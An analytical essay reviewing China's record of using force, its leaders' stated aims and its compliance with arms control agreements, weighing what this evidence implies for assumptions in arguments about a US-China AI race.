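In November 1978 Vietnam signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, China's main enemy at the time. The next month Vietnam invaded Cambodia and soon overthrew the Khmer Rouge, Beijing's allies. On 17 February 1979 China sent about 200,000 soldiers across Vietnam's northern border. They took the provincial capital of Lang Son in early March. Beijing then announced a withdrawal, which it completed by mid-March. Both armies had lost thousands of men.

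China's quick withdrawal and Beijing's talk of teaching Vietnam a lesson both fit the punishment account. But the attack was not much of a surprise, because Deng Xiaoping had spoken publicly of such a lesson on a visit to the United States a few weeks earlier, while Chinese troops gathered on the border. China has often given warnings of this kind. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals its threats, found systematic deterrent signals in all four Taiwan cases it examined, from 1991 to 2004.

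The war also did not change Vietnam's conduct in Cambodia, where its troops stayed until 1989. Scobell explains that Chinese leaders could still regard the war as a success because they judge an operation by its effect on the "overall situation" rather than by the battlefield result. They thought the war was worthwhile if it deterred the Soviet Union and Vietnam from further adventures for a few years. By this standard, he writes, they believe that every Chinese use of force has succeeded. Leaders who believe that have little reason to become more cautious.

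Fravel leaves the 1979 war with Vietnam out of his data because China's main aim was to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion, not to win territory. This is consistent with his theory, which is about land, but it excludes China's largest offensive since the Korean War. He also acknowledges that falling bargaining power does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese-held hilltops in 1980, 1981 and 1984, which had a similar purpose. A contest over AI would resemble the rivalry behind these attacks more than a border dispute, so his theory is weakest on the kind of conflict most relevant to forecasting an AI race.

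### Active defence and Mao's debt to the classics

China calls its military doctrine "active defence". Mao used the term in 1936 for a campaign that begins with retreat, wears the enemy down and ends with an offensive that destroys its ability to fight. He preferred to let the enemy strike first, partly so that it would look like the aggressor and partly because its first move would reveal its weak points.

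Later strategists stretched the idea of active defence. In *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992*, Johnston cites a 1989 article in a Chinese military journal that recommends "exploiting the first opportunity to defeat the enemy", a phrase very close to the Chinese term for pre-emption. Scobell thinks active defence is a real strategic idea rather than just propaganda, but agrees that it is loose enough to cover a pre-emptive strike. A rival therefore learns little about who would shoot first from a Chinese promise to act only in self-defence.

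In 1996 Johnston argued that Mao's strategy continued the parabellum pattern he had found in the military classics. He again used cognitive mapping, on four texts Mao wrote between 1936 and 1957 while facing very different enemies. In all four texts, superior force was crucial to defeating the enemy, and defence was only a stage on the way to attack. Mao regarded conflict as constant and even desirable. He thought a struggle with a principal enemy could end only with that enemy's destruction, though he would make temporary alliances with lesser opponents. He also insisted on the flexibility that the classics call *quan bian*.

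Johnston found some evidence that Mao took these ideas from the tradition. A school note from 1913, before Mao had read Lenin or Clausewitz, appears to paraphrase a passage from the *Methods of the Sima* about killing some people so that others may live. But Johnston admitted the evidence was spotty. Mao also wrote three of the four texts while fighting the Nationalists or the Japanese, when almost any commander would have stressed defeating the enemy.

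Johnston also compared Mao's ideas with China's behaviour. In data on foreign policy crises up to 1985, China used violence in eight of 11, or about 73 percent, compared with 18 percent for the United States, 27 percent for the Soviet Union and 12 percent for Britain in 1927–85. China's share of power relative to its main rival had grown in the year before it fought in Korea in 1950, over Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, on the Soviet border in 1969 and in Vietnam in 1979. Its share relative to the United States fell before a 1962 crisis over Taiwan that ended without violence.

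This pattern supports parabellum less than it first appears to. Parabellum predicts that China attacks when it is strong, but in all of these years China was only slightly less weak than before, and still much weaker than the United States or the Soviet Union. Johnston acknowledged that China's relative power also grew in several years when it did not fight. He treated such growth as a necessary condition for war, which is hard to establish from so few crises.

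Johnston compared national shares of industrial and military power, while Fravel looks at who is gaining ground in a particular dispute. China could be growing stronger overall while losing its hold on a border or an island, so both men could be right about 1969. But their accounts imply different forecasts. In Johnston's, China becomes more dangerous as it rises, whereas in Fravel's the danger depends on whether Beijing thinks it is losing ground in a particular dispute.

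### Counting the disputes that stayed peaceful

China used force or coercion in all six cases in the table. Johnston criticised an earlier book by Gerald Segal for selecting cases this way, because someone who studies only conflicts cannot learn what prevents them.

Johnston's 1998 study avoids the problem by using a database of 2,042 militarized disputes worldwide from 1815 to 1992. In a militarized dispute, a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The database rates a state's hostility in each dispute from 1, for no military response, to 5, for war. To distinguish more finely between levels of violence, Johnston multiplied this rating by a number from 1 to 21 for the most serious action taken. A threat to impose a blockade scores 4, and the use of weapons of mass destruction in an all-out war would score 105.

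Between 1949 and 1992 China was the second most dispute-prone major power, after the United States. Once in a dispute, China was more violent than average, while the United States was less violent than average. If there were no real difference, China's average hostility would exceed the norm by this much only about 1.2 percent of the time. But *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* warns against calling China the second most aggressive power, because the count includes disputes that other countries started. China's rate fell to 0.3 disputes a year in the early 1990s, the lowest of the major powers, though the paper considers the numbers too small to show a trend.

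Fravel starts at an earlier stage, with conflicting claims to land, whether or not anyone has threatened force. He found 23 such disputes between 1949 and 2005. China used force in six of them, 16 times in all, and offered concessions in 17. He counts a use of force only if it involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, or if China seized territory, which excludes small clashes between border guards. The land China took by force amounts to less than 3 percent of the territory it disputed. According to Fravel's study of compromise, China settled 17 of the disputes, usually for less than half of the contested land. Eight of its compromises came in the 1990s, when its power was growing quickly.

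These numbers are strong evidence against the idea that China attacks whenever it is strong enough. It could have coerced Burma or Kazakhstan, but it made substantial concessions to both. It fought its frontier wars against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours most able to challenge its control of disputed land.

Violence occurred in 73 percent of the crises but in only 26 percent of the territorial disputes. The rates differ mainly because the crisis data start once relations have already broken down, so they leave out the many disputes that China settled quietly.

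China's mostly peaceful record in territorial disputes can also mislead. By Fravel's count, China used force in only two of the 17 disputes it settled, but in four of the six that remained open: Taiwan, the Indian border, and the Paracel and Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. China settled most of the easier disputes first. Someone estimating the risk of war over Taiwan should therefore give more weight to the five uses of force in that dispute than to peaceful settlements such as the treaty with Burma.

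Newer data extend the count but don't resolve the disagreement. The Militarized Interstate Confrontation series covers 1816 to 2014, according to its *Data User Agreement*. Three of the ten pairs of countries with the most years of confrontation include China: 56 years with Japan, 51 with the United States and 47 with Russia. Russia also appears in three of the ten pairs, including 61 years with the United States. The totals include years well before the People's Republic was founded, and a year of confrontation with Japan may be one when Japan was invading China.

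### Pressure at sea since 2012

Recent disputes at sea help test whether China became more violent as it grew stronger. In the South China Sea, it used military coercion in the 1990s, refrained from coercion between 2000 and 2006, and resumed it after 2007, mostly by non-military means. In 2012 it took control of Scarborough Shoal after a stand-off with the Philippines, and restricted imports of Philippine bananas. It later built artificial islands on reefs it already held in the Spratlys and put military equipment on them.

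Parabellum correctly predicts that a stronger China would push harder, but not that a government with a much better navy would rely mainly on coast guard ships and trade restrictions. One possible explanation is that the navy makes these tools more effective, since smaller countries know it could back up the coast guard. If so, counting battles underestimates how much China uses its strength.

China's dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands followed the pattern Fravel expects. Fravel (2016), in *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands*, traces China's escalation to two Japanese actions, the detention of a Chinese fishing vessel in September 2010 and the government's purchase of three of the islands in September 2012. China's claim was already weak because Japan controlled the islands, and Beijing saw it becoming weaker. The Japanese government bought the islands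 partly to keep them from Tokyo's nationalist governor, but China treated the purchase as a provocation. The dispute appeared to have stabilised by late 2013.

Fravel's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2008 he expected the Senkaku dispute to remain volatile, and it did. But he also thought that agreements had effectively neutralised the disputes over the Spratlys and the Indian border. In June 2020 a fight in the Galwan Valley killed 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers. India had been building roads near the disputed border, so his theory can explain the clash in hindsight, but it did not lead him to expect one.

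### From borders to AI

The six cases are not fully independent of one another. Mao made the decisions in 1950, 1962 and 1969, and rivalry with Moscow influenced the decisions in both 1969 and 1979. Fravel's larger set of 16 uses of force has the same problem, since five were over Taiwan and four were against India. Someone who treats them as 16 separate tests of China's character will be too confident in their conclusions.

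None of these conflicts was a competition to develop a technology. Soldiers can seize a hill or an island overnight, and both sides can see who holds it. An ambush could damage an American data centre, but it would not give China a better AI model. If Fravel's theory applied to AI at all, it would suggest that Beijing is most likely to take risks when it believes it is falling permanently behind. That would be a reason to worry about plans to offer China a deal only after it has lost the race.

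The record offers little support for the assumption that Beijing seeks global dominance. Fravel treats territorial disputes as a key test of whether a country is a status quo power, broadly content with the international order, or a revisionist power, which seeks to change or replace it. China's compromises in these disputes look more like those of a status quo power, but its claim to Taiwan does not fit that description. For most of this period, China could not have fought far from home, so its restraint in distant regions is weak evidence of what it would do with more power. A government can also accept its borders and still want to rewrite the world's rules on trade or technology.

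There is less support for the assumption that China will race whatever Washington does, because American behaviour seems to have affected Beijing's decisions on force. In June 1962, when China feared an attack from Taiwan, an American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support one, and the crisis passed. In 1999 and 2002, Taiwanese presidents made statements that Beijing regarded as moves towards independence. The United States quickly repeated that it recognised one China, and Beijing did not use force. We can't know whether Beijing would have used force without that reassurance, but these cases suggest that American reassurance can work when it addresses a specific Chinese fear.

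China's past uses of force don't show how it would respond to American restraint on AI, which Beijing might see as an opportunity rather than a reassurance. The closest evidence is that Beijing did not become more belligerent towards Taiwan while the United States was fighting in Iraq after 2003. But attacking Taiwan risked a disastrous war that China was not equipped to win, and training a larger AI model during an American pause would carry no such risk.

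## Evidence from speeches, Party documents and leaders' beliefs

China's record of using force cannot show what its leaders would do with much more power than they have had, so many analysts study what those leaders say they want. The Party publishes speeches, plans, white papers, a daily newspaper and a theory journal, and schools teach Xi Jinping's ideas from primary level onwards. Among scholars who know this material well, some see a government occupied with its own borders and survival, while others see a plan to displace the United States.

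### Counting phrases in Party texts

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) makes the most systematic recent case that Beijing's aims are limited. It analyses 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and concludes that China is a status quo power that cares more about the stability of its regime than about expanding abroad. According to the introduction published in Pekingnology, the main sources were speeches by Xi and other senior officials, the Party newspaper People's Daily, and Qiushi, a magazine that explains the Party's latest policies.

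They concentrated on three expressions. Foreign analysts often treat two of them, "struggle" and "the East is rising and the West is declining", as signs of ambition. The third, "no intention to replace the United States", is a denial.

Kang's team found that "struggle", which sounds warlike in English, mostly refers to domestic problems such as corruption and poverty, according to a review on the Sinica Podcast's website. Brookings' *Douzheng* found a similar pattern in Xi's speech to the 2022 Party Congress, where he used the word 22 times. The most common use, which appeared seven times, treated the spirit of struggle as a personal virtue. Four uses concerned the military, and two called on the Chinese people to resist outside interference.

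Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What China Doesn't Want*, found the famous slogan about East and West in only 32 People's Daily articles. They think it describes how China's leaders see power shifting rather than what they want, and they note that Xi often follows it with a promise not to change or replace the United States. In an internal speech in 2023, Xi used the slogan to praise China's domestic policies and added that China could not export its model.

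Xi referred to the United States in 176 speeches between 2012 and 2024, most often when discussing cooperation and development. Kang's team also read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and in English translation. They found no statement that China wants to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

Kang and colleagues infer from this evidence that China's aims are unambiguous, enduring and limited. Beijing's published list of core interests has been the same since 2011, before Xi took power, and consists of Party rule, political stability, sovereignty, territory and development. Its territorial claims are older than that list. In 1895 the Qing negotiator Li Hongzhang told Japan that Taiwan was a province and that China could not cede it, and in 1958 Mao said that China would never compromise on the island. The Qing empire at its height covered 13 million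 square kilometres, compared with 9.42 million for China today, and Beijing does not claim most of the lost territory.

The most important finding for the race argument is that these aims did not grow as China became rich. If this finding is right, there is less reason to fear that better AI would lead China to expand its aims.

### Objections to the counts

The choice of phrases affects the result. A search for "no intention to replace the United States" will find denials because the phrase is itself a denial. Chinese officials also talk of "advancing towards the center of the world stage", which was not among the three expressions. The Center for Strategic Translation describes this as a goal for 2049 and a rare statement of what China's revival would mean for the rest of the world, but adds that most of the goals for 2049 are domestic. The phrase also does not necessarily mean that China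 would be the only country at the center. Including it would therefore qualify the finding that China looks inward, but would not overturn it.

In summer 2026 the journal that had published the article printed four letters disputing it. In one of them, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that counting words can miss crucial evidence (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*). Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, so a search for "the United States" will not find the attacks. For example, China's national security white paper of May 2025 accuses "some countries" of launching tariff, trade and technology wars against China, a clear reference to the United States. The speeches that do name America also probably include many that Xi gave to diplomats and visiting Americans, when any leader would talk about cooperation.

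People's Daily may also make Beijing look more inward-looking than it is. Under Xi, the paper has carried far less foreign news than under his predecessors, according to the Mercatus Center. His government may care less about the world, or editors may have decided that readers should hear less about it.

In another letter, Gruffydd-Jones (2026, *Correspondence*) welcomes the challenge to the view that China seeks hegemony, but objects to the method because the data show "what China says it wants". Kang's team had already acknowledged that nobody can know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric, but argued that they are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones thinks this does not solve the problem, since a government can teach its citizens things that its leaders do not believe.

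Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, also criticises how Kang's team selected its evidence. According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, he says the selection makes it easy to treat a lack of evidence for an aim as evidence that China does not hold it. Denny Roy of the East-West Center argues in Asia Times that Chinese officials leave out aims that sound dishonourable. He says they never announce that they intend to bully a neighbour, hack a foreign company or hold a foreigner as a political hostage, yet they do all of these things.

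In the letters, Doshi and colleagues also argue that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, it acts more often and accepts more risk now that it is stronger. They say the article seriously overlooks China's clashes with neighbours. Roy explains in Asia Times why a constant list of claims is not very reassuring. China inherited vast claims from a fallen empire, so it had little need to add new ones, although he says it has made some in Bhutan. It has since become more able to enforce its claims.

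Kang's team published a reply with the letters. Zenobia Chan, a member of the team, had written separately in *The Defensive Aggressor* (2026) that Beijing's goals have changed little since 1949 but its tactics have changed as American pressure has grown. She calls China a "defensive aggressor", a state whose leaders think they are protecting themselves while foreigners see expansion. For example, when American pressure led to the removal of a Hong Kong company from ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of the shipping companies that temporarily took over. Chinese leaders thought they were securing a trade route, while others saw coercion.

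Now that China has a stronger navy, its old claims are a greater danger to Taiwan and the Philippines than they were in 1960. But the distinction between goals and tactics still matters for the assumption about China's aims, because pressing an old claim harder is poor evidence of a wish to dominate the world.

### Coding a leader's verbs

Operational code analysis measures a leader's beliefs about politics and strategy, known as his operational code, by coding the verbs in his speeches. Nathan Leites of the RAND Corporation introduced the idea in the early 1950s to study the Soviet Politburo, and Stephen Walker and colleagues later turned it into a counting procedure.

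The coder takes each statement in which someone acts towards someone else and records whether the actor is the speaker's own side ("self") or anyone else ("other"). The verb then gets a score for how friendly or hostile it is and whether it describes words or deeds:

| | Cooperative | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing an attitude | Support, +1 | Oppose, −1 |
| Announcing a future act | Promise, +2 | Threaten, −2 |
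| Acting | Reward, +3 | Punish, −3 |

If Xi repeated the white paper's complaint in a speech and said that some countries "have launched tariff wars" against China, the statement would score −3, because the actor is coded as "other", the target is China, and launching a tariff war is a hostile deed. The coder does not need to know which countries Xi means, so this method avoids the problem with euphemisms that Ghiselli and Hall found in the search for "the United States".

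Researchers combine these scores into indices. To measure how friendly a leader thinks the world is, they take the share of his statements about others that are cooperative and subtract the share that are hostile. If 12 of 20 such statements are cooperative and eight are hostile, the index is 0.6 minus 0.4, or +0.2, on a scale from −1 to +1. The same calculation for statements about his own side measures how cooperative his strategy is. To estimate how much control he thinks he has over events, they calculate the share of all statements in which his own side is the one acting. They infer his tolerance for risk from whether his statements concentrate on a few types of action or cover many.

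Huiyun Feng applied this approach to earlier leaders of the People's Republic in *Chinese Strategic Culture and Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2007). She concluded that Chinese strategic culture was mainly defensive, whereas Johnston had found the parabellum outlook in Mao's writings. In 2013 she and Kai He extended the method to Xi, who had just become president. Their scores measure the beliefs he expressed then, before more than a decade in which his power grew and relations with Washington worsened.

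The scores are easy to reproduce but harder to interpret. Mao's line that China "will surely counterattack if attacked" counts as a threat by self and scores −2, although a leader who repeats it may only want to prevent a war. Speechwriters also choose many of the verbs, and a leader who wants to seem peaceful can choose peaceful ones. Changes in the scores over time are probably more informative than any single score, since a constant habit of reassurance would not produce them.

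### Pillsbury's hawks and Doshi's documents

Michael Pillsbury, a longtime Pentagon adviser, argued in *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015) that China has used deception to hide a strategy to replace the United States. According to Mattis's *A Shaky Case for Chinese Deception* (2015), his main evidence is the work of Chinese military researchers who study the Warring States period, before China's first unification, for ways to topple a dominant power. Pillsbury thinks these hawkish researchers sometimes understand their leaders' thinking better than the moderates Americans usually meet do. He also relies on his own time in government and on two people he calls defectors, "Mr. White" and "Ms. Green".

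Mattis checked parts of this against the public record. Pillsbury claims that China manipulated President Nixon into the rapprochement of the early 1970s, and dates Beijing's first signals to 1969. But Nixon had called for a new relationship with China in a 1967 article, and in a memo of 1 February 1969 he told his staff to encourage the idea that his administration was exploring one. Pillsbury also counts two Chinese nuclear tests near the Soviet border as welcoming signals to Washington, but they took place at Lop Nur, China's only test site.

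The story of the defectors has similar problems. Pillsbury gives enough detail about Ms. Green for Mattis to identify her as Katrina Leung, whom the FBI ran as an informant for more than 18 years despite signs that she was working for Chinese intelligence. She was never a Chinese official and had been a US permanent resident since 1972, so she was not a defector. Pillsbury does not show that her reassuring reports persuaded any analysts who advised the government. Mattis still considers some of Pillsbury's broader concerns sensible, and thinks China probably did exploit American eagerness for rapprochement.

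Almost nothing could count against Pillsbury's thesis, because he treats Chinese praise for America as a traditional form of deception. The writings of hawks show that some officers want to overtake the United States, but not that the Politburo has adopted their programme.

Johnston disputes another of Pillsbury's claims, that trade and engagement were supposed to make China share Western views but failed to do so. In *Failure of Engagement* (2019), Johnston argues that there are several international orders, for trade, arms control, human rights and so on, rather than one liberal order that a country either supports or opposes. China can accept some of these orders and resist others, so "revisionist" is too simple a label.

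Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) also argues that China wants to displace the United States, but on much better evidence. At the book's launch, the host from Brookings (2021) described its sources as Party documents, speeches and leaders' memoirs. Doshi argues that Beijing changed its strategy each time its leaders revised their view of American power. After the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, they set out to blunt American influence over China. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began to build their own influence in Asia. They expanded this effort worldwide around 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump.

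A speaker in CFR's *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* reasons that a Leninist party concentrates control in a small group to achieve large aims, so any Chinese strategy should appear in what that group writes. This also counts against an entirely secret plan like the one Pillsbury alleges, because millions of officials would need to know the strategy to carry it out for decades.

Doshi's argument can be tested in ways that Pillsbury's can't, because it ties changes in strategy to dates. A historian could check whether Party language and Chinese conduct changed together after 2008. The argument is weakest where it infers leaders' intentions from their perceptions. Brookings' *The long game*, an excerpt from Doshi's book, sets a Qing statesman's lament about China's decline beside Xi's view that current global changes, which he calls "great changes unseen in a century", are an opportunity. But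 a leader can believe that a rival is declining and welcome it without planning to take the rival's place. In the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Recognize and Understand Great Changes of a Century*, six Chinese scholars agree that American power is waning but disagree widely about how hard it will be for China to guide the order that follows.

Doshi and Kang read many of the same kinds of document but reach opposite conclusions, mainly because they weight them differently. Kang's team asks what Chinese leaders talk about most, while Doshi looks for authoritative passages about strategy. A plan to displace America could take up one paragraph of a speech mostly about domestic policy and barely show up in a word count. But a reader who searches thousands of pages for signs of such a plan will find some whether or not it exists.

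### A government that fears America

*Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong* (Scobell and He, 2026) rejects both the idea that China has a master plan and the idea that it poses no danger. Andrew Scobell, who proposed the cult of defense, and Kai He, Feng's co-author, call Beijing's intentions "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused". In their account, China's leaders fear that the United States wants to break up the country and end Communist rule. These leaders are confident about the next few years but worried about the longer term, and many of China's long-range plans in economics, technology and weapons are a response to that worry.

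Scobell and He argue that American analysts often count China's ships and factories correctly but then assume the worst about how Beijing will use them, and that Chinese leaders make the same mistake about America. They recommend reading what Beijing publishes, both for foreigners and for its own officials. They are sceptical of attempts to find a grand strategy in these texts, because they regard grand strategy as something scholars construct. Xi has never given a speech on "the grand strategy of China", and a decade ago the prominent Chinese scholar Wang Jisi argued that China had none.

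The article applies this approach to the trade war of 2025. When the Trump administration raised tariffs on China to 125 percent in April, it expected economic pain to make Beijing give in. Anyone who took Beijing's stated priorities seriously would have been more doubtful, because Beijing puts Party rule ahead of economic growth, and leaders who fear their own people's anger cannot be seen to surrender to the country they call their main threat. China retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare earth exports, and by October the two sides had agreed to a temporary truce. This explanation is partly hindsight, since the article appeared afterwards. But it gives a definite reason to expect China to resist, even though a calculation of its export losses suggested it would give in.

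Beijing's own words can hide a real danger. Scobell and He explain that Beijing uses "peaceful reunification" with Taiwan to mean a long campaign of coercion that stops short of open war. They also think Beijing's aims could grow. If China took Taiwan, its leaders might look further into the western Pacific and seek a sphere of influence there, despite their repeated promise never to seek hegemony. Scobell and He consider this unlikely in the near future.

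### When public words reveal intentions

A statement is evidence of a government's intentions only if a government with different intentions would have been less likely to make it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing seeks global dominance. If a China with limited aims would deny seeking dominance 95 percent of the time, and a China seeking dominance would deny it 85 percent of the time, a denial should lower the estimate only to about 28 percent. If Beijing instead did something that a China with limited aims would do 60 percent of the time and a China seeking dominance only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall to 12.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a denial is weak evidence when either kind of government would probably make it. Thousands of repetitions add little because they all follow one Party line, which makes them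 closer to one piece of evidence than to thousands.

The audience matters because a government has less reason to mislead the officials who must carry out its policy. *The Use of So-Called as a Propaganda Device in China* compares propaganda for Chinese and foreign readers in more than 45,000 articles from Xinhua, the state news agency. It finds that the two are broadly similar, though propaganda for foreigners emphasizes cooperation more. This suggests that Beijing does not tell its own people something completely different, but also that its speeches to foreigners overstate its willingness to cooperate. Both kinds of propaganda are public, so instructions to officials, memoirs and internal speeches are better evidence. The main strength of Doshi's sources is that they include such material.

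Statements are also more informative when breaking them would hurt a leader politically. Abandoning the claim to Taiwan would do Xi serious political damage at home, so the public should believe him when he repeats it. Pekingnology applies the same reasoning to China's statements about peace, arguing that leaders would find it politically difficult to openly contradict a message taught to 1.4 billion people. That is probably true of a war that Beijing admitted was aggressive, but Chinese leaders have described nearly all their wars as defensive, so the promise of peace restrains them much less than it appears to. A reader commenting on the article noted that imperial Japan expanded under the slogan of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West.

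The best check on China's stated intentions is its past conduct. For decades, China has acted on its vows not to yield on sovereignty and its stated willingness to settle most land borders. But it attacked India and Vietnam despite claiming that it never strikes first. Its promise never to seek hegemony has not been tested in this way, because China has never been strong enough to dominate the world.

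### Global dominance and smaller aims

People who say that China "wants to dominate" often don't say what it wants to dominate. Minran Liu, writing in Pearls and Irritations, distinguishes between dominating East Asia, dominating the world, seeking more influence over Australia and preparing to invade it. He also asks people who believe in Chinese ambition what evidence would change their minds, which is an equally useful question for people who believe in Chinese restraint.

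The texts are strong evidence that Beijing wants to control Taiwan and other disputed territory and to keep the Party in power. They are reasonable evidence that it wants less American power near its coast and a larger say in how the world is run. Doshi's documents make it plausible that some leaders hope to replace the United States as the leading power in Asia, and perhaps beyond. But being the leading power is different from ruling all other countries, and none of these writers cites an authoritative text in which Chinese leaders adopt the goal of ruling them. The strong form of the aim assumption therefore lacks support, although the leaders' denials are only weak evidence against it.

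A Chinese lead in AI would be unsafe even if China's aims were milder. If Scobell and He are right, China's leaders believe that America wants to destroy their government. With that belief and a decisive strategic advantage, they might treat America as the Qing treated the Zunghars.

We cannot infer from these speeches what Chinese leaders would want if superintelligence made global dominance easy, because they formed their stated aims in a world where the United States could resist them. Kang's evidence that those aims persisted as China rose from poverty is the best available reason to expect them to stay limited. But China still had powerful rivals after that rise, and it might not have them after gaining a decisive lead in AI.

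## Evidence from arms control and other agreements

Race narratives often assume that China would sign an AI agreement and then cheat. China's record with earlier agreements is better evidence than its leaders' speeches, because outsiders have had decades to compare its promises with its actions. China has kept some promises under inspection and broken others that nobody could inspect. It has also tripled its nuclear arsenal in a few years without breaking any agreement.

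### Inspectors in Chinese chemical plants

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. Members promise never to make, keep or use chemical weapons. They must declare past weapons programmes and admit international inspectors to plants that handle listed chemicals. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice.

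China declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention that it had once run a small weapons programme and had dismantled it. Inspectors checked the former production sites and have since made hundreds of visits to Chinese plants. No member requested a challenge inspection, the strictest check available, in the convention's first 25 years.

American officials still have doubts. In 2003 they alleged that China had an advanced chemical weapons research programme, but by 2010 they said the evidence was insufficient. More recently the State Department has declined to certify China's compliance because of Chinese research on toxins and drugs that could incapacitate people. These suspicions concern laboratory research, which routine factory inspections would probably miss.

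China gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its chemical weapons programme was small, and its chemical industry would have lost trade if China had stayed out. The convention also required Japan to clean up the chemical shells its army left in China in 1945, and it applied the same inspection rules to every member.

### A test ban that is not in force

Giving up nuclear tests was a bigger sacrifice for China. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after its last announced test. China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban preserved an American advantage in weapons design.

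China agreed to host about a dozen of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring facilities, which detect explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. It was much warier of on-site inspections. In negotiations, it wanted each inspection to require the votes of two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council, while the United States wanted a simple majority. They settled on 30 votes. Inspections cannot start until the treaty enters into force, which requires both countries to ratify it. Neither has done so, and the US Senate voted it down in 1999.

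In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. Beijing denied it. The head of the test-ban treaty organisation said its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion at that time, but that the network reliably detects only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A smaller test could have escaped notice, so the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

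### Promises about missiles and hacking

China never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In early 1992 it promised the United States directly that it would follow the group's guidelines, and the United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies. American intelligence then concluded that China had sent parts of its M-11 missile to Pakistan, and Washington imposed sanctions again in 1993.

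Beijing argued that the M-11's range was too short for the guidelines to cover it. But a missile that carries a heavy warhead 280 kilometres can carry a lighter one further, so a 1994 agreement covered any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the limit. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, and in 2002 it published export rules. Its sales of complete missiles largely stopped, but some Chinese companies kept selling parts and technology. The United States was still imposing sanctions on suppliers to Pakistan in 2024. None of these commitments included inspections, which made it hard to tell whether Beijing had approved a sale or failed to prevent it.

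In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. The two governments set up regular talks and a hotline for complaints, but had no way to inspect each other's hackers.

The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, after the United States indicted five Chinese officers and while Xi was tightening his control of the armed forces. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that hacking had dropped dramatically after the agreement but that China was now well outside its bounds. Some of the apparent drop may also have occurred because China moved the work from soldiers to civilian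 intelligence officers, who were harder to catch.

| Commitment | Promise | Checks China accepted | What China did | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Give up chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections | Dismantled its declared programme and admitted inspectors; American doubts about research | Low cost, equal rules, benefits to industry |
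| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | No nuclear explosions | Monitoring stations; on-site inspections only once in force | No announced tests, no ratification; disputed accusation about 2020 | Fear of isolation |
| Missile exports, 1992–2000 | No exports of missiles above a set range and payload, or help in building them | None | Broke the early pledge, by the American account; later ended most sales of complete missiles, but not of parts | Sanctions and the wish for better relations |
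| Commercial hacking, 2015 | No state theft of trade secrets for companies | Talks and a hotline | Hacking fell, then returned by 2018 | Threat of sanctions, then worsening relations |

China complied best with the chemical convention, which let inspectors check but also required China to give up the least. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of low demands. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned against inferring too much from good compliance, because governments mostly sign agreements that require little change. A limit on advanced AI could require far more of China than the chemical convention did.

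China's record is worse where Party control or territory was at stake. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997. In 2017 a Chinese spokesman said the treaty no longer had any practical significance, and three years later Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. China also rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, although it belonged to the convention under which the tribunal was set up. If Beijing came to see advanced AI as essential to the Party's survival, these precedents would outweigh the reassurance offered by the chemical convention.

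### Learning and adaptation

China joined many arms control agreements in the 1980s and 1990s, having earlier dismissed most of them as superpower tricks. In a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*, Johnston asked whether this meant its leaders had changed their minds. In his terms, a government learns when its interests or its beliefs about the world change, for example if its leaders come to think that limits on weapons make the country safer. It adapts when it keeps its aims but changes its tactics in response to changing pressures.

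A government may sign an arms control treaty because its thinking about security has changed, or because signing serves its existing aims, which Johnston calls adaptation. To distinguish the two in China's case, he looked at which agreements it joined and how its officials talked about security. He found mostly adaptation. China tended to prefer agreements that required little of it or constrained the superpowers more, and its officials still thought in terms of relative power. He also noticed a growing community of Chinese arms control specialists, who might spread different ideas over time.

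The distinction between learning and adaptation matters most after a government signs an agreement. A government that has learned should keep to a limit even without outside pressure, while one that has adapted will reconsider when it has less to lose by cheating or the balance of power changes. The return of commercial hacking looks like adaptation, since restraint faded after relations with Washington worsened and the threat of sanctions was no longer effective.

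The test ban fits this pattern less well. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston points out that nobody paid China to sign or threatened it with sanctions, and that its weapons programme would have benefited from more tests. He concludes that China's leaders cared about their standing and did not want to be blamed for blocking a popular treaty. That motive could also help an AI agreement that most countries supported, but it would do much less to prevent breaches that nobody would notice.

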